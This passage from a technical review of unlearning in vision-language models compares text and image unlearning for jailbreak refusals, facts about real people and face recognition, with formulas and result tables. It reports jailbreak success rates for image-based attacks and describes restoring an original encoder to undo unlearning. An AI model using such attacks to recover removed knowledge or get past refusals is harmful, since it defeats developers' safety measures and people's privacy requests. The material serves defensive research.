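Here $x$ can be a name or a portrait. If text training lowers the probability of the genre given Carmen, the model loses the fact for both kinds of input. If it only makes the model worse at linking the name to Carmen, the model can still recall the genre from her portrait. Training with pictures could likewise weaken either the fact or the recognition of her face. Real models may not recall facts in two separate steps, but the formula gives a testable prediction that unlearning should transfer fully if it changes $P(a \mid e)$, and not at all if it changes only $P(e \mid x)$ for one kind of input.

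*EASE* (2026) describes a similar problem in contrastive models, which learn to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. If a developer edits only the image side, the text side still encodes the old pairing, and further training can use that pairing to restore what the edit removed.

### Harmful requests

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their idea on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained only the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. Their loss combined gradient ascent on harmful answers, ordinary training toward replies such as "I cannot assist with this", and a KL penalty for changes in the model's outputs on harmless questions.

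For text unlearning, the harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of written questions and answers. For image unlearning, they came from FigStep, which shows harmful requests as writing inside a picture. The experimenters also tried ordinary fine-tuning toward refusals, on FigStep and on a more varied set of image attacks called JailBreakV. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe:

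| Training | Written prompts | Image attacks: Jailbreak in Pieces | Image attacks: miniJailBreakV | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Text unlearning | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Image unlearning, FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Text unlearning clearly made image attacks less successful on both models. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the success rates of the two attacks fell from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs barely changed on either model. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that text unlearning emitted 67 grams of carbon dioxide, compared with 428 grams for the image experiments.

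They also conclude that unlearning with images has no added benefit, but the evidence is weaker. FigStep is small and contains only one kind of attack. When they fine-tuned on JailBreakV instead, the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces fell to 7.9%, close to the result for text unlearning. They didn't try unlearning on JailBreakV, and they attribute the weaker image results to the data's poor coverage. The experiment therefore shows that varied text worked better than a narrow set of pictures, with about a sixth of the computation.

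Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, compared the two formats more evenly by training on the same examples with or without pictures. They used VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests about images, and wrote descriptions to replace the pictures. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.524 when every example kept its picture and 0.575 when every example was text. The best random mixture, with three quarters of the examples converted to text, scored 0.826. Their own method, which uses gradients to choose which examples to convert, scored 0.847, so most of the gain came from mixing the two formats. Training on text suppressed unsafe replies better than training on images alone, but training on text alone could weaken the model's use of images.

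In the CLEAR paper, Dontsov and colleagues object that Chakraborty and colleagues' datasets were designed for safety alignment, not unlearning, so the results may make unlearning look more effective than it is. One of the printed replies supports this objection. When a user showed the text-unlearned model a picture and asked how to smuggle the objects in it onto a plane, the model identified them as crack pipes, then declined to help. It had learned to refuse, but it retained information about what the objects were and what they were for.

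### Facts about real people and places

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested factual knowledge with UNLINK-VL, a benchmark covering 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks, films and organisations. They kept only subjects that the models could recognise both by name and from pictures before unlearning, and they used different pictures for unlearning and testing.

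Each fact comes in a text version and an image version, which differ only in how they identify the person. For example, the text version of one training passage says that Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania. The image version shows her photograph and says that the person in the picture was born there. The test questions also come in both versions.

The experimenters ran gradient ascent, NPO, direct preference optimisation and refusal training on Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Here, direct preference optimisation teaches the model to prefer a false passage to the true one. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they ran each method twice, once changing all the weights and once training only a low-rank adapter. These are the accuracies, in percent, for NPO on that model with all weights changed:

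| Unlearning data | Forgotten facts, asked by name | Forgotten facts, asked by picture | Retained facts, asked by name | Retained facts, asked by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Text | 49.8 | 71.0 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| Pictures and text | 62.9 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

Unlearning with text removed 41% of the model's original accuracy on questions that named the subject, but only 14% on questions with a picture. Unlearning with pictures removed 45% on picture questions and 26% on questions that named the subject. The effect therefore shrank by about 27 percentage points from text to pictures and 19 from pictures to text.

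NPO had the largest gap in both directions. Averaged over the four methods and both ways of training, the gap was 21.2 points from text to pictures and 12.2 from pictures to text. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained only with adapters, also had a larger gap from text to pictures (14.0 to 16.2 points) than from pictures to text (6.3 to 10.3 points).

In the 8-billion-parameter model, 19% to 34% of the effect of unlearning with text carried over to picture questions, while 58% to 66% of the effect of unlearning with pictures carried over to questions that named the subject. The paper's abstract describes unlearning with pictures as still effective under text tests, which is generous because at least a third of the effect was lost in every case.

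The apparent transfer to images may be general damage to the model. After text unlearning with NPO, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the forgotten subjects and by 11.9 points for the retained ones. Across all eight combinations of method and training, the forgotten subjects lost at most 2.6 points more than the retained ones. Unlearning with pictures was more selective on named questions, where NPO lowered accuracy by 22.2 points for forgotten subjects and 12.5 for retained ones.

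After text unlearning with NPO, the model was asked about Taylor Swift's birthplace. It replied that it didn't know the exact location when the question named her, but answered "West Reading" when the question came with her picture.

For facts, these results count against the simple bottleneck account. The language model had changed enough to fail many named questions, but it could still answer most of the picture questions, so it must have had another way to reach the facts. Picture training may transfer better because the model has to recognise the person in a photograph before it can predict a fact about her, so training may affect both the recognition and the fact. Text training may depend more on the name. UNLINK-VL doesn't test this explanation.

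*PULSE* (2025) also found that unlearning lowered accuracy more on questions with pictures than on text-only questions. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% with pictures, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% without them. The paper suggests that unlearning may only break the link between an image and the knowledge about it.

UNLINK-VL has results for all four combinations of unlearning and testing in the table, but Liu, Chen and colleagues trained with text and pictures only in separate runs, so there is no result for a model that unlearned the same real facts through both. Dontsov and colleagues used text and pictures together on CLEAR's invented authors and found that this worked better than using either alone. UNLINK-VL also lacks a comparison model that never learned the facts. Rewording the questions recovered some answers. After text unlearning with NPO, it raised accuracy on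 named questions from 49.8% to 55.6%.

### Measuring the gap between modalities

*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model forgets the same knowledge when asked with and without a picture. It covers 500 invented people and 153 real ones. Each fact has a text-only question and a question with an image, and both come in multiple-choice, cloze and open forms.

To compare unlearning through text, images or both, they subtract the unlearned model's score from the original model's score on each kind of question. If forgetting is consistent, the two drops should be similar. In the UNLINK-VL figures above, text unlearning lowers the score by 35.3 points on named questions and 11.6 on picture questions, a gap of 23.7 points. Unlearning with pictures lowers the scores by 22.2 and 37.4 points, a gap of 15.2.

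On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang, Li and colleagues found that text unlearning worked best on text questions and image unlearning on image questions. Training on both reduced the mismatch, but giving one far more weight than the other made training unstable and forgetting worse. Earlier experiments on MLLMU-Bench had suggested that removal is incomplete when the type of input changes.

But equal drops in text and image accuracy don't guarantee that a fact is protected. Suppose a model knows ten facts about Carmen. After unlearning, it fails on five of them when a question names her and on the other five when it shows her portrait. Both accuracies fall by 50 points, so the gap is zero, but someone who tries both kinds of question can still get all ten facts.

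A better privacy measure would count the facts a user can reach by at least one route. UNLINK-VL's published averages give only a lower bound on this count. After NPO, users could still reach at least 71% of the facts in the text-unlearned model and at least 63% in the picture-unlearned one.

Whether a gap is a failure also depends on the developer's goal, since methods such as MMUnlearner create one on purpose.

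### Why harmful requests may transfer better than faces

A harmful request is harmful whether it arrives as text or as a picture. To help someone hide drugs shown in a picture, the language model has to represent the objects as drugs, and text training can teach it to refuse once it does so. A broad refusal is also acceptable for harmful requests, since a developer wants the model to decline them regardless of who asks or what the picture looks like.

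Unlearning a fact about Carmen depends on recognising her in particular, because the model should stop giving her genre while still answering questions about other authors. A written training example contains no information about which face is hers. Replacing her portrait with a description doesn't solve this. "A woman standing beside a bookcase" could describe many people, and a caption that includes her name means the model no longer has to recognise her face.

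When UNLINK-VL trained the model to say "I don't know" about its targets, only 28% to 32% of the effect on named questions carried over to picture questions, about the same as for NPO. This counts against another possible explanation, that refusals transfer more easily than the loss of a fact. The trigger for a reply therefore seems to matter more than whether the reply is a refusal.

The two kinds of test also measure success differently. In a jailbreak test, any refusal counts as a success, so a model that refuses too often can score well unless the experimenters also check harmless requests. UNLINK-VL includes questions about retained subjects, which makes general damage easier to see.

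These explanations rely on comparing experiments that used different models, data and losses. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would use the same loss and matched text and image data to unlearn both harmful requests and facts about people in one model, such as Qwen3-VL-8B.

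## Choosing which parts of a vision-language model to change

Besides choosing text or pictures as training data, a developer can choose which weights the training may change. For example, changing the image encoder can affect whether the model recognises Carmen's portrait, but not how it answers a written question that only names her, because text does not pass through the encoder.

### What each part should erase and harm

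- *Image encoder.* Changing it could stop the model recognising Carmen's face without touching her written biography. But the encoder processes every picture, so the model might get worse at seeing other things too.
- *Projector.* *SineProject* (2025) describes this small network as the only path from the image to the language model, and argues that changes to it directly affect how stable unlearning is. A change here could block her face, but it could also distort every other picture.
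- *Language model.* Changing it could remove Carmen's genre for questions with and without her portrait. It also puts the model's other knowledge and its writing at risk.
- *Selected neurons.* Changing a few neurons in both the encoder and the language model might do less damage, provided that the developer can find the right ones and the model doesn't need them for anything else.

Several research groups train only the encoder. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists six methods that do this.

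### MMUnlearner's masked update

Huo and colleagues want a model to stop recognizing Carmen's face but keep its text knowledge about her and its understanding of all other visual content. Single Image Unlearning, covered in the next section, was an earlier attempt to erase visual patterns, but Huo and colleagues made keeping the text knowledge part of the task.

Their method, MMUnlearner, can change any part of the model but decides weight by weight. It first measures how sensitive the original model's loss on a dataset $D$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

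$$S_D(\theta_i) = \left(\frac{\partial L(D)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

This score, called saliency, approximates an entry of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how much a model's predictions depend on its weights. The program computes it on a target set $T$, which contains picture questions about the people to forget, and on a preserved set $P$, which contains text questions about those people and both kinds of question about everyone else. It then builds a mask:

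$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_T(\theta_i)/S_P(\theta_i) \ge \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 1$ in all the experiments. If a weight's gradient is 0.3 on the target set and 0.1 on the preserved set, the ratio is 9 and the weight passes. With the two gradients reversed, the ratio is 1/9 and the mask protects it. Written as plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the update is

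$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla L(D_f) - \nabla L(D_r)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is gradient difference, except that the gradient-ascent half moves only the weights that pass the mask.

On MLLMU-Bench, MMUnlearner lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on picture questions about the forgotten people from 45.8% to 31.2%. Gradient difference, the best of four plain gradient methods on these questions, lowered it to 40.0%. MMUnlearner also lowered accuracy on text questions about the same people from 38.4% to 34.2%. Since guessing gives 25%, MMUnlearner removed about 70% of the above-chance accuracy on picture questions and 31% on text questions, compared with 28% and 36% for gradient difference. On Qwen2-VL-7B, MMUnlearner lowered picture accuracy from 55.2% to 44.0% and text accuracy only from 55.0% to 54.4%.

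One of the invented people, Anika Graves, is an architect born in 1985. After unlearning with each of the gradient methods, the model still identified her as an architect when shown her picture, but it gave her birth year as 1992 when asked about her by name. After MMUnlearner, it identified her as a marine biologist from the picture and still gave the correct birth year.

Part of this advantage may come from extra information. The mask's formula includes text questions about the forgotten people, although Huo and colleagues state that they used text questions only for evaluation. If the mask did use them, MMUnlearner had information about what to protect that the other methods lacked. All the methods also shared one learning rate, and Chew and colleagues showed that the choice of learning rate can determine how methods rank. MMUnlearner forgot the most on CLEAR too, but Huo and colleagues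 warn against relying on those results because small changes in settings made models collapse completely.

### MANU's pruned neurons

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) proposed modality-aware neuron unlearning (MANU), which needs no gradient training. MANU runs questions with and without pictures through the model and records how strongly each neuron responds. These neurons are in the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks between attention layers, of both the encoder and the language model.

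Each neuron $n$ gets four importance scores. The simplest compares its average response to questions with pictures, $\bar z_{\text{pic}}$, and without them, $\bar z_{\text{text}}$:

$$I_{\text{abs}}(D, n) = \frac{|\bar z_{\text{pic}} - \bar z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar z_{\text{pic}} + \bar z_{\text{text}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Two others make the same comparison using how often the neuron responds and its total squared response. The last measures how much its responses vary. MANU adds the four scores into a total $I$ and divides the total on the forget set by the total on the retain set:

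$$S_n = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}$$

It then sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

Three of the four scores measure a difference between modalities, which is an odd fit for the goal of removing facts from both. Under the formula above, a neuron with average responses of 3 to pictures and 1 to text scores 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to Carmen's portrait and her name scores 0, even though it is a good candidate for storing something about Carmen herself.

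The experimenters pruned 2% of the neurons in their main runs. When the task was to forget 10% of the people in MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 49.2% to 38.4% on the forget set and from 46.7% to 44.9% on the retain set. Idefics2-8B's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% on the forget set and from 47.5% to 44.0% on the retain set. These figures are averages over questions with and without pictures.

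Pruning quickly stopped being selective as more neurons were removed. At 10% pruning, LLaVA's accuracy was 34.8% on the forget set and 34.2% on the retain set, so the extra pruning had lowered accuracy about three times as much for the retained people as for the forgotten ones. Liu and colleagues call the work a preliminary study and say that its robustness to attacks still needs testing.

### Editing a path of neurons

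MANU scores neurons one at a time. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects that information moves through a model layer by layer, so the neurons that matter should form a path. Its method, MIP-Editor, finds one path in the language model for text questions and another in the encoder for picture questions.

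For text, let $F$ be the probability of the correct answer and $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ the responses of the neurons on a candidate path through $N$ layers. The program scales all these responses up from near zero to full strength in $m$ steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{path score} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde w_n \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde w_1, \dots, \tfrac{k}{m}\tilde w_N\big)}{\partial w_l}$$

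The picture score has the same form but uses the log-probability of the answer and squares each gradient. Testing every path would take too long, so the program builds one path layer by layer. Starting at the first layer, it adds the neuron that gives the highest score so far. This can miss the best path overall.

MIP-Editor first sets the neurons on both paths to zero. It then trains only those neurons, using a version of RMU.

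After unlearning 5% of MLLMU-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 39.2% to 4.8% with pictures and from 49.6% to 9.6% without them. Like some of the scores on GEMMU, these are far below the 25% expected from guessing. On the retain set, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 58.2% with pictures but fell from 47.2% to 36.8% without them. Li and colleagues call the rise an improvement in retention, but retention can't explain accuracy higher than it was before unlearning. Training on the retained answers could explain it. They describe an ordinary training loss on those answers, although their final objective leaves it out.

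The effect was smaller on LLaVA, where accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 56.8% to 38.4% with pictures and from 50.4% to 36.8% without them. On Qwen, text forgetting also weakened as the number of people to forget grew, and text accuracy was still 36.4% when 10% of the people were to be forgotten.

Li and colleagues tested whether paths matter more than individually chosen neurons by switching off all but the top-ranked neurons in each layer. The model's answers were best with about 512 path neurons per layer, while MANU's selection needed about 8,192 to come close. This suggests that the path neurons are important to the model, but it doesn't show that they are specific to the forgotten people, because the test also used retained people.

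### Keeping the language model's knowledge by distillation

The simplest way to protect the language model is to freeze it. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) does this and trains only the visual part. Its loss covers picture and text questions about the target and about everyone else, with a weight that balances forgetting against preservation. Distillation preserves the visual knowledge about everyone else. The goal is for the model to fail picture questions about the target but still answer text ones correctly. Text questions don't use the visual part, so freezing the language model guarantees the second half of that goal. A high score on text questions is therefore not evidence that the training worked well.

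*Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) also freezes the language model. This method moves the target's visual representations away from the retained ones and restricts each update to a null space, meaning a set of changes that leave retained inputs unaffected. In the simplest case, if $X$ holds a layer's inputs for retained pictures and $\Delta W$ is the change to its weights $W$, requiring $\Delta W X = 0$ gives

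$$(W + \Delta W)X = WX$$

so the layer treats those pictures exactly as before. The guarantee covers only pictures represented in $X$.

*Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (VGID for short) doesn't single out any part of the model. It uses the original model as the teacher and makes it forgetful for the occasion. For a picture $v$ and question $t$ about a person to forget, the teacher sees random noise $v'$ in place of the picture, and an instruction $c$ not to reveal anything about the person:

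$$\pi_T(y \mid v, t) = \pi_0(y \mid v', c, t)$$

The student sees the real picture without the instruction and learns to give the teacher's answer. On retained questions, it learns to match the original model:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

The method adds noise because the instruction alone had little effect. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, even the strictest wording only lowered the overlap between the model's open answers and the correct ones from 0.571 to 0.458. After distillation with both noise and instruction, the student scored 0.200 on the forget set, and its retain score fell from 0.496 to 0.441.

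Hiding the face can't be the whole explanation, since a plain white picture hides it just as well but left the student at 0.420. The benefit was much smaller on altered portraits and reworded questions, where overlap fell from 0.212 to 0.151. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VGID did more harm than good to multiple-choice accuracy, which fell by 13 points on the forget set and 23 on the retain set.

VGID's robustness test added a request to ignore any earlier unlearning instructions. Overlap rose only to 0.220, but the test was easy to pass because the student's prompt contained no such instructions.

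### The five methods side by side

These results are LLaVA-1.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench before and after unlearning. For MANU, MIP-Editor and VGID, the forget set contained 5% of the people.

| Method | Part changed | Data used | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner | Masked weights in all parts | Picture questions, and text questions for the mask | Pictures: 45.8% to 31.2%; text: 38.4% to 34.2% | Pictures: 45.2% to 44.2%; text: 37.5% to 35.1% |
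| MANU | Pruned neurons in encoder and language model | Picture and text questions | Average of both: 51.7% to 41.3% | Average of both: 46.1% to 43.4% |
| MIP-Editor | Neuron paths in encoder and language model | Picture and text questions | Pictures: 56.8% to 38.4%; text: 50.4% to 36.8% | Pictures: 51.6% to 47.2%; text: 52.6% to 47.3% |
| Visual knowledge distillation | Visual part only | Picture and text questions | Goal: fail with pictures, pass with text | Text answers unchanged by design |
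| VGID | No part singled out | Picture questions | Overall: 49.2% to 35.0% | Overall: 51.6% to 50.8% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because starting accuracies differ by up to 15 points even for the same kind of question, and the forget scores cover different mixtures of questions. Even on this same model and benchmark, plain gradient ascent lowered forget-set accuracy by 2.6 points on questions with pictures in Huo and colleagues' experiment, by 7.3 points in MANU's and by 11.7 points in VGID's. In VGID's experiment, retain accuracy rose under gradient ascent, so VGID's advantage over it was only 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, though much larger on open answers.

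Reruns of newer methods also vary. When Li and colleagues ran MANU on LLaVA, it barely lowered picture accuracy on the forget set, from 56.8% to 56.0%. They used one training configuration for all the methods, and MANU's effect depends heavily on how many neurons it prunes.

### Whether a fact has a location

All five methods except VGID assume that a developer can find the right place to intervene. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* relies on the common assumption that visual knowledge is mostly in the visual part and text knowledge in the language model. Huo and colleagues' ablation gives some reason to doubt it. They ran MMUnlearner on LLaVA three times, allowing different parts to change:

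| Parts changed | Forgotten people, pictures | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, pictures | Celebrities, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
| Language model and projector | 30.4% | 33.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% |
| Encoder | 33.6% | 33.0% | 42.4% | 38.3% |
| All | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 46.7% |

Accuracy on pictures of the forgotten people fell about equally in all three runs. Even if the encoder alone held the visual knowledge, changing only the other parts could still produce this result, because a picture has to pass through every part in turn and a break in any of them stops the answer. The ablation therefore shows where a developer can interrupt recognition, but not where the model stores the visual knowledge.

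Changing only the encoder did the most damage to the model's performance on celebrity pictures. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the mask, which they built without celebrities in the preserved set. A better choice of data might therefore prevent the damage.

A more serious problem is that changing only the encoder apparently lowered text accuracy on the forgotten people by more than five points, although a text-only question never reaches the encoder. The experimenters may have supplied some image with the text questions, sampled the answers at random, or changed other weights by mistake. Whatever the reason, differences of a few points in this table can't support a claim about location.

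MIP-Editor's ablations raise a similar puzzle. On Qwen, changing only the encoder path left text accuracy unchanged at 49.6%, as expected, and changing only the language-model path lowered it to 41.6%. Changing both lowered it to about 9%, and the encoder changes can't directly cause that further drop. Joint training may have changed the language-model neurons more strongly, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

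They also set the chosen neurons to zero without the RMU step, and picture accuracy on the forgotten people was 43.6%, slightly higher than before unlearning. If those neurons had held the facts, accuracy should have fallen. Applying RMU to the whole model, without selecting neurons, cut that accuracy to 8.0%, but it also cut picture accuracy on retained people from 37.7% to 14.7%. Most of the forgetting therefore seems to come from RMU, while the choice of neurons limits the loss of accuracy on retained people.

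The methods' designers disagree on whether visual or textual knowledge is easier to remove. Liu and colleagues found that gradient methods trained on picture questions worked well on pictures and poorly on text. Huo and colleagues found the reverse with the same model and benchmark. When Li and colleagues reran methods on LLaVA, gradient difference lowered text accuracy more, while KL minimisation lowered picture accuracy more.

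An ablation on a robot-control model also suggests that no single part is responsible. *VLA-Forget* (2026) tested OpenVLA-7B, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Changing the language model alone suppressed unwanted actions better than changing the encoder or projector alone, but changing all three gave the best balance. The paper concludes that the behaviour is spread across the model. The result would also fit a behaviour that is stored in one place but blocked more thoroughly when several parts are changed.

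Swapping parts between the original and unlearned models would distinguish erasing a fact from blocking a route to it. If a developer changes only the encoder, the language model still stores Carmen's genre and responds to the old vectors for her portrait, so putting the original encoder back would undo the unlearning. This attack is practical on a model with public weights because many vision-language models are built on encoders that anyone can download. If the model still fails with its original encoder and projector, the language model itself has changed how it handles her portrait. Even then, the model may still give the fact when asked about her by name. Neither Huo and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a swap.

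Changing the encoder may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and only wants to stop strangers identifying people in photographs, but it wouldn't fulfil a request to delete Carmen's genre.

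## Forgetting faces and personal information

When someone uploads a portrait of Carmen Montenegro, a vision-language model can recognise the face as a particular person from its training data, link that person to her name, and recall facts about her, such as her genre. Unlearning can stop one of these abilities and leave the others working.

Suppose Carmen, who writes historical fiction, asks a company to remove her information from its model, and afterwards the model can't name her from a portrait. If it still answers "historical fiction" when shown the portrait and asked what this woman writes, it has lost her name but still recognises her face. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result after gradient ascent with a KL penalty. The model avoided Donald Trump's name but still answered a factual question about him correctly. A model might instead lose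 the facts about Carmen but still name her from a picture, so a stranger who photographed her in the street could use her name to look up those facts.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, want a model to forget the names, addresses and medical histories attached to faces but still be able to describe the faces. They point out that anyone who uploads a picture has already seen the face, so hiding features such as hair colour would protect nobody. Training a model to ignore such features could also damage its ability to interpret images in general.

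### Single Image Unlearning

Single Image Unlearning (SIU) targets recognition and deliberately keeps the facts. It needs only one picture of each target, because a developer may not have many. Li and colleagues build four kinds of training example around that picture, and use Trump to illustrate them:

1. *A wrong name.* To see how a model behaves when it doesn't know someone, they showed it 190 private photographs of people it couldn't have met in training. It tended to answer "man", "woman" or a made-up name such as "John". They therefore train it to call Trump something else, such as Jacob Campbell.
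2. *A new appearance.* With the first kind alone, the model used both names for the same face. The second kind gives Trump an invented visual description.
3. *A true fact.* The first two kinds together made the model forget facts about Trump as well, so the third restates one.
4. *Other subjects.* These examples protect knowledge that has nothing to do with him.

The model trains on these examples with the ordinary loss plus a KL penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$. A plain KL penalty would work against the unlearning, since the original model's predictions include Trump's name. SIU therefore masks it in two places:

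$$\ell_{\text{masked}} = \sum_t s_t \sum_v k_v\, \pi_0(v \mid \cdot)\, \log\frac{\pi_0(v \mid \cdot)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid \cdot)}$$

Here $t$ runs over positions in the training text and $v$ over the vocabulary. The first mask, $s_t$, is 0 wherever the text contains the new name, so the penalty doesn't discourage the model from learning that name. The second, $k_v$, is 0 for the tokens of the old name. Both are 1 everywhere else.

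The second mask also lowers the old name's probability. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Donald" as the next word, 0.15 to "a" and 0.05 to "the". With "Donald" masked, the penalty is smallest when the new model assigns 0.75 to "a", 0.25 to "the" and 0 to "Donald".

Li and colleagues also built MMUBench, a benchmark with 20 targets, including people, cartoon characters and painting styles. Each target has at least 50 pictures, one for training and the rest for testing. Their main results cover only one target, Donald Trump. Every method succeeded on the training picture, but the results differed on new pictures. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, SIU scored 99% for forgetting, compared with 58% for "I don't know" training and 36% for gradient ascent. On the 13-billion-parameter version, SIU scored 90%, "I don't know" training 11% and gradient ascent 25%. SIU also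 kept the smaller model's average on general picture benchmarks at 60.7, while gradient ascent cut it to 9.0.

When the task was to forget all 20 targets at once, the model trained with gradient ascent scored 100% for forgetting because it answered every question by repeating the word "image". The model trained with SIU scored 97% and gave readable answers.

After SIU, the model misnamed both Trump and his wife Melania in a photograph of their family, but it recognised her when the experimenters cropped the picture to show her alone. Li and colleagues call this a "positive butterfly effect" and suggest that the model had inferred who she was partly from the man beside her. This side effect is still an error about someone nobody had asked the model to forget. The invented name could cause a similar problem if it belongs to a real person.

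### FIUBench: private facts behind a face

Private facts about an ordinary person are rare in training data, and researchers can't easily find out which ones a model has learned. Ma and colleagues therefore train models on invented ones. Their benchmark, FIUBench, pairs 400 synthetic faces with random names, addresses, phone numbers, incomes, health records and criminal histories. GPT-4o wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each face.

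The evaluation has two stages. A model first learns all 400 people through fine-tuning, and then an unlearning method tries to remove 5% of them. A comparison model trains only on the other 95%. These are the results for LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Utility | Private keywords revealed | Revealed when reworded | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 88.6 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
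| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| KL minimisation | 78.2 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 42.1 |
| Refusal training | 64.5 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 |

The membership score is based on the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely words in an answer. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the text was probably in the model's training data.

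Refusal training seems to protect people best when judged only by the answers. The refusal-trained model reveals fewer private keywords than the comparison model, which gets some right by guessing. But its membership score is about five times as high, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the facts are still in the model. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B showed the same pattern, scoring 0.3 for keywords and 42.3 for membership.

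This conclusion depends on which answers the score uses. Ma and colleagues say they compute it on the "generated answer" to each question. If they mean the correct answers that GPT-4o generated, the high score is good evidence that the model still retains the facts. If they mean the unlearned model's own replies, a confident "I cannot answer that" would also score highly, so the score would be little evidence of what the model remembers.

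Gradient ascent came close to the comparison model on all three privacy measures but lost more than half of its utility. No method matched that model on both privacy and utility.

### PPU-Bench: deleting part of what a model knows

A real person may want a model to lose her medical history but keep her books. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, test this on 500 famous people, using 12,167 facts from Wikipedia that Qwen3-VL-8B already knew. Each fact comes with a question that names the person and one that shows a picture instead. There are three tasks:

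- *Complete*: forget everything about some of the people, up to 30% of them.
- *Selective*: forget the sensitive facts about each person and keep the rest. For Stephen King, the sensitive facts include his addiction and the van that hit him in 1999, but also his public support for gun control.
- *Personalised*: forget the facts that each person would choose. Three language models played the person, and a fact went into the forget set if at least two of them picked it. Playing Jimi Hendrix, they asked to remove between six and nine of 24 facts, such as details of his childhood and military discipline.

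These are Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracies, in percent, before and after unlearning with gradient difference. The last row adds a method that Guang and colleagues propose:

| Task | Forgotten facts, by picture | Forgotten facts, by name | Kept facts, by picture | Kept facts, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (30%) | 60.4 to 14.0 | 60.0 to 62.3 | 62.1 to 62.7 | 62.3 to 64.6 |
| Selective | 65.3 to 34.8 | 60.2 to 31.2 | 59.9 to 64.4 | 62.3 to 65.4 |
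| Personalised | 62.5 to 58.9 | 57.5 to 52.7 | 61.2 to 64.8 | 63.1 to 65.5 |
| Personalised, with boundary loss | 62.5 to 23.5 | 57.5 to 32.3 | 61.2 to 60.6 | 63.1 to 62.8 |

In the complete task, the model seems to have forgotten these people when shown their pictures, but it answers the same questions slightly better than before when given their names. Guang and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppressed recognition and left the facts in place. Gemma3-12B gave almost the same result, with accuracy falling from 62.7% to 10.7% with pictures and staying at about 63% with names. One of the four options is always "I don't know" or "None of the above", so scores below 25% don't necessarily mean that the model is avoiding the right answer.

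The selective task rules out this shortcut. The same face appears in both the forget set and the retain set, so a model that stopped recognising King would also fail the questions about his novels. Training has to separate the facts, which probably explains why accuracy fell by about 30 points both with and without a picture. Training also lowered scores on MMBench, a general test of understanding pictures, from 90.1% to 84.2% for Qwen and from 82.5% to 62.4% for Gemma.

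Gradient difference barely worked on the personalised task. Sensitive facts tend to share topics, such as illness, so in the selective task a model may learn to avoid those topics. That strategy fails when one person deletes a fact that another keeps.

The boundary loss compares each forgotten fact $f$ with each kept fact $r$ about the same person:

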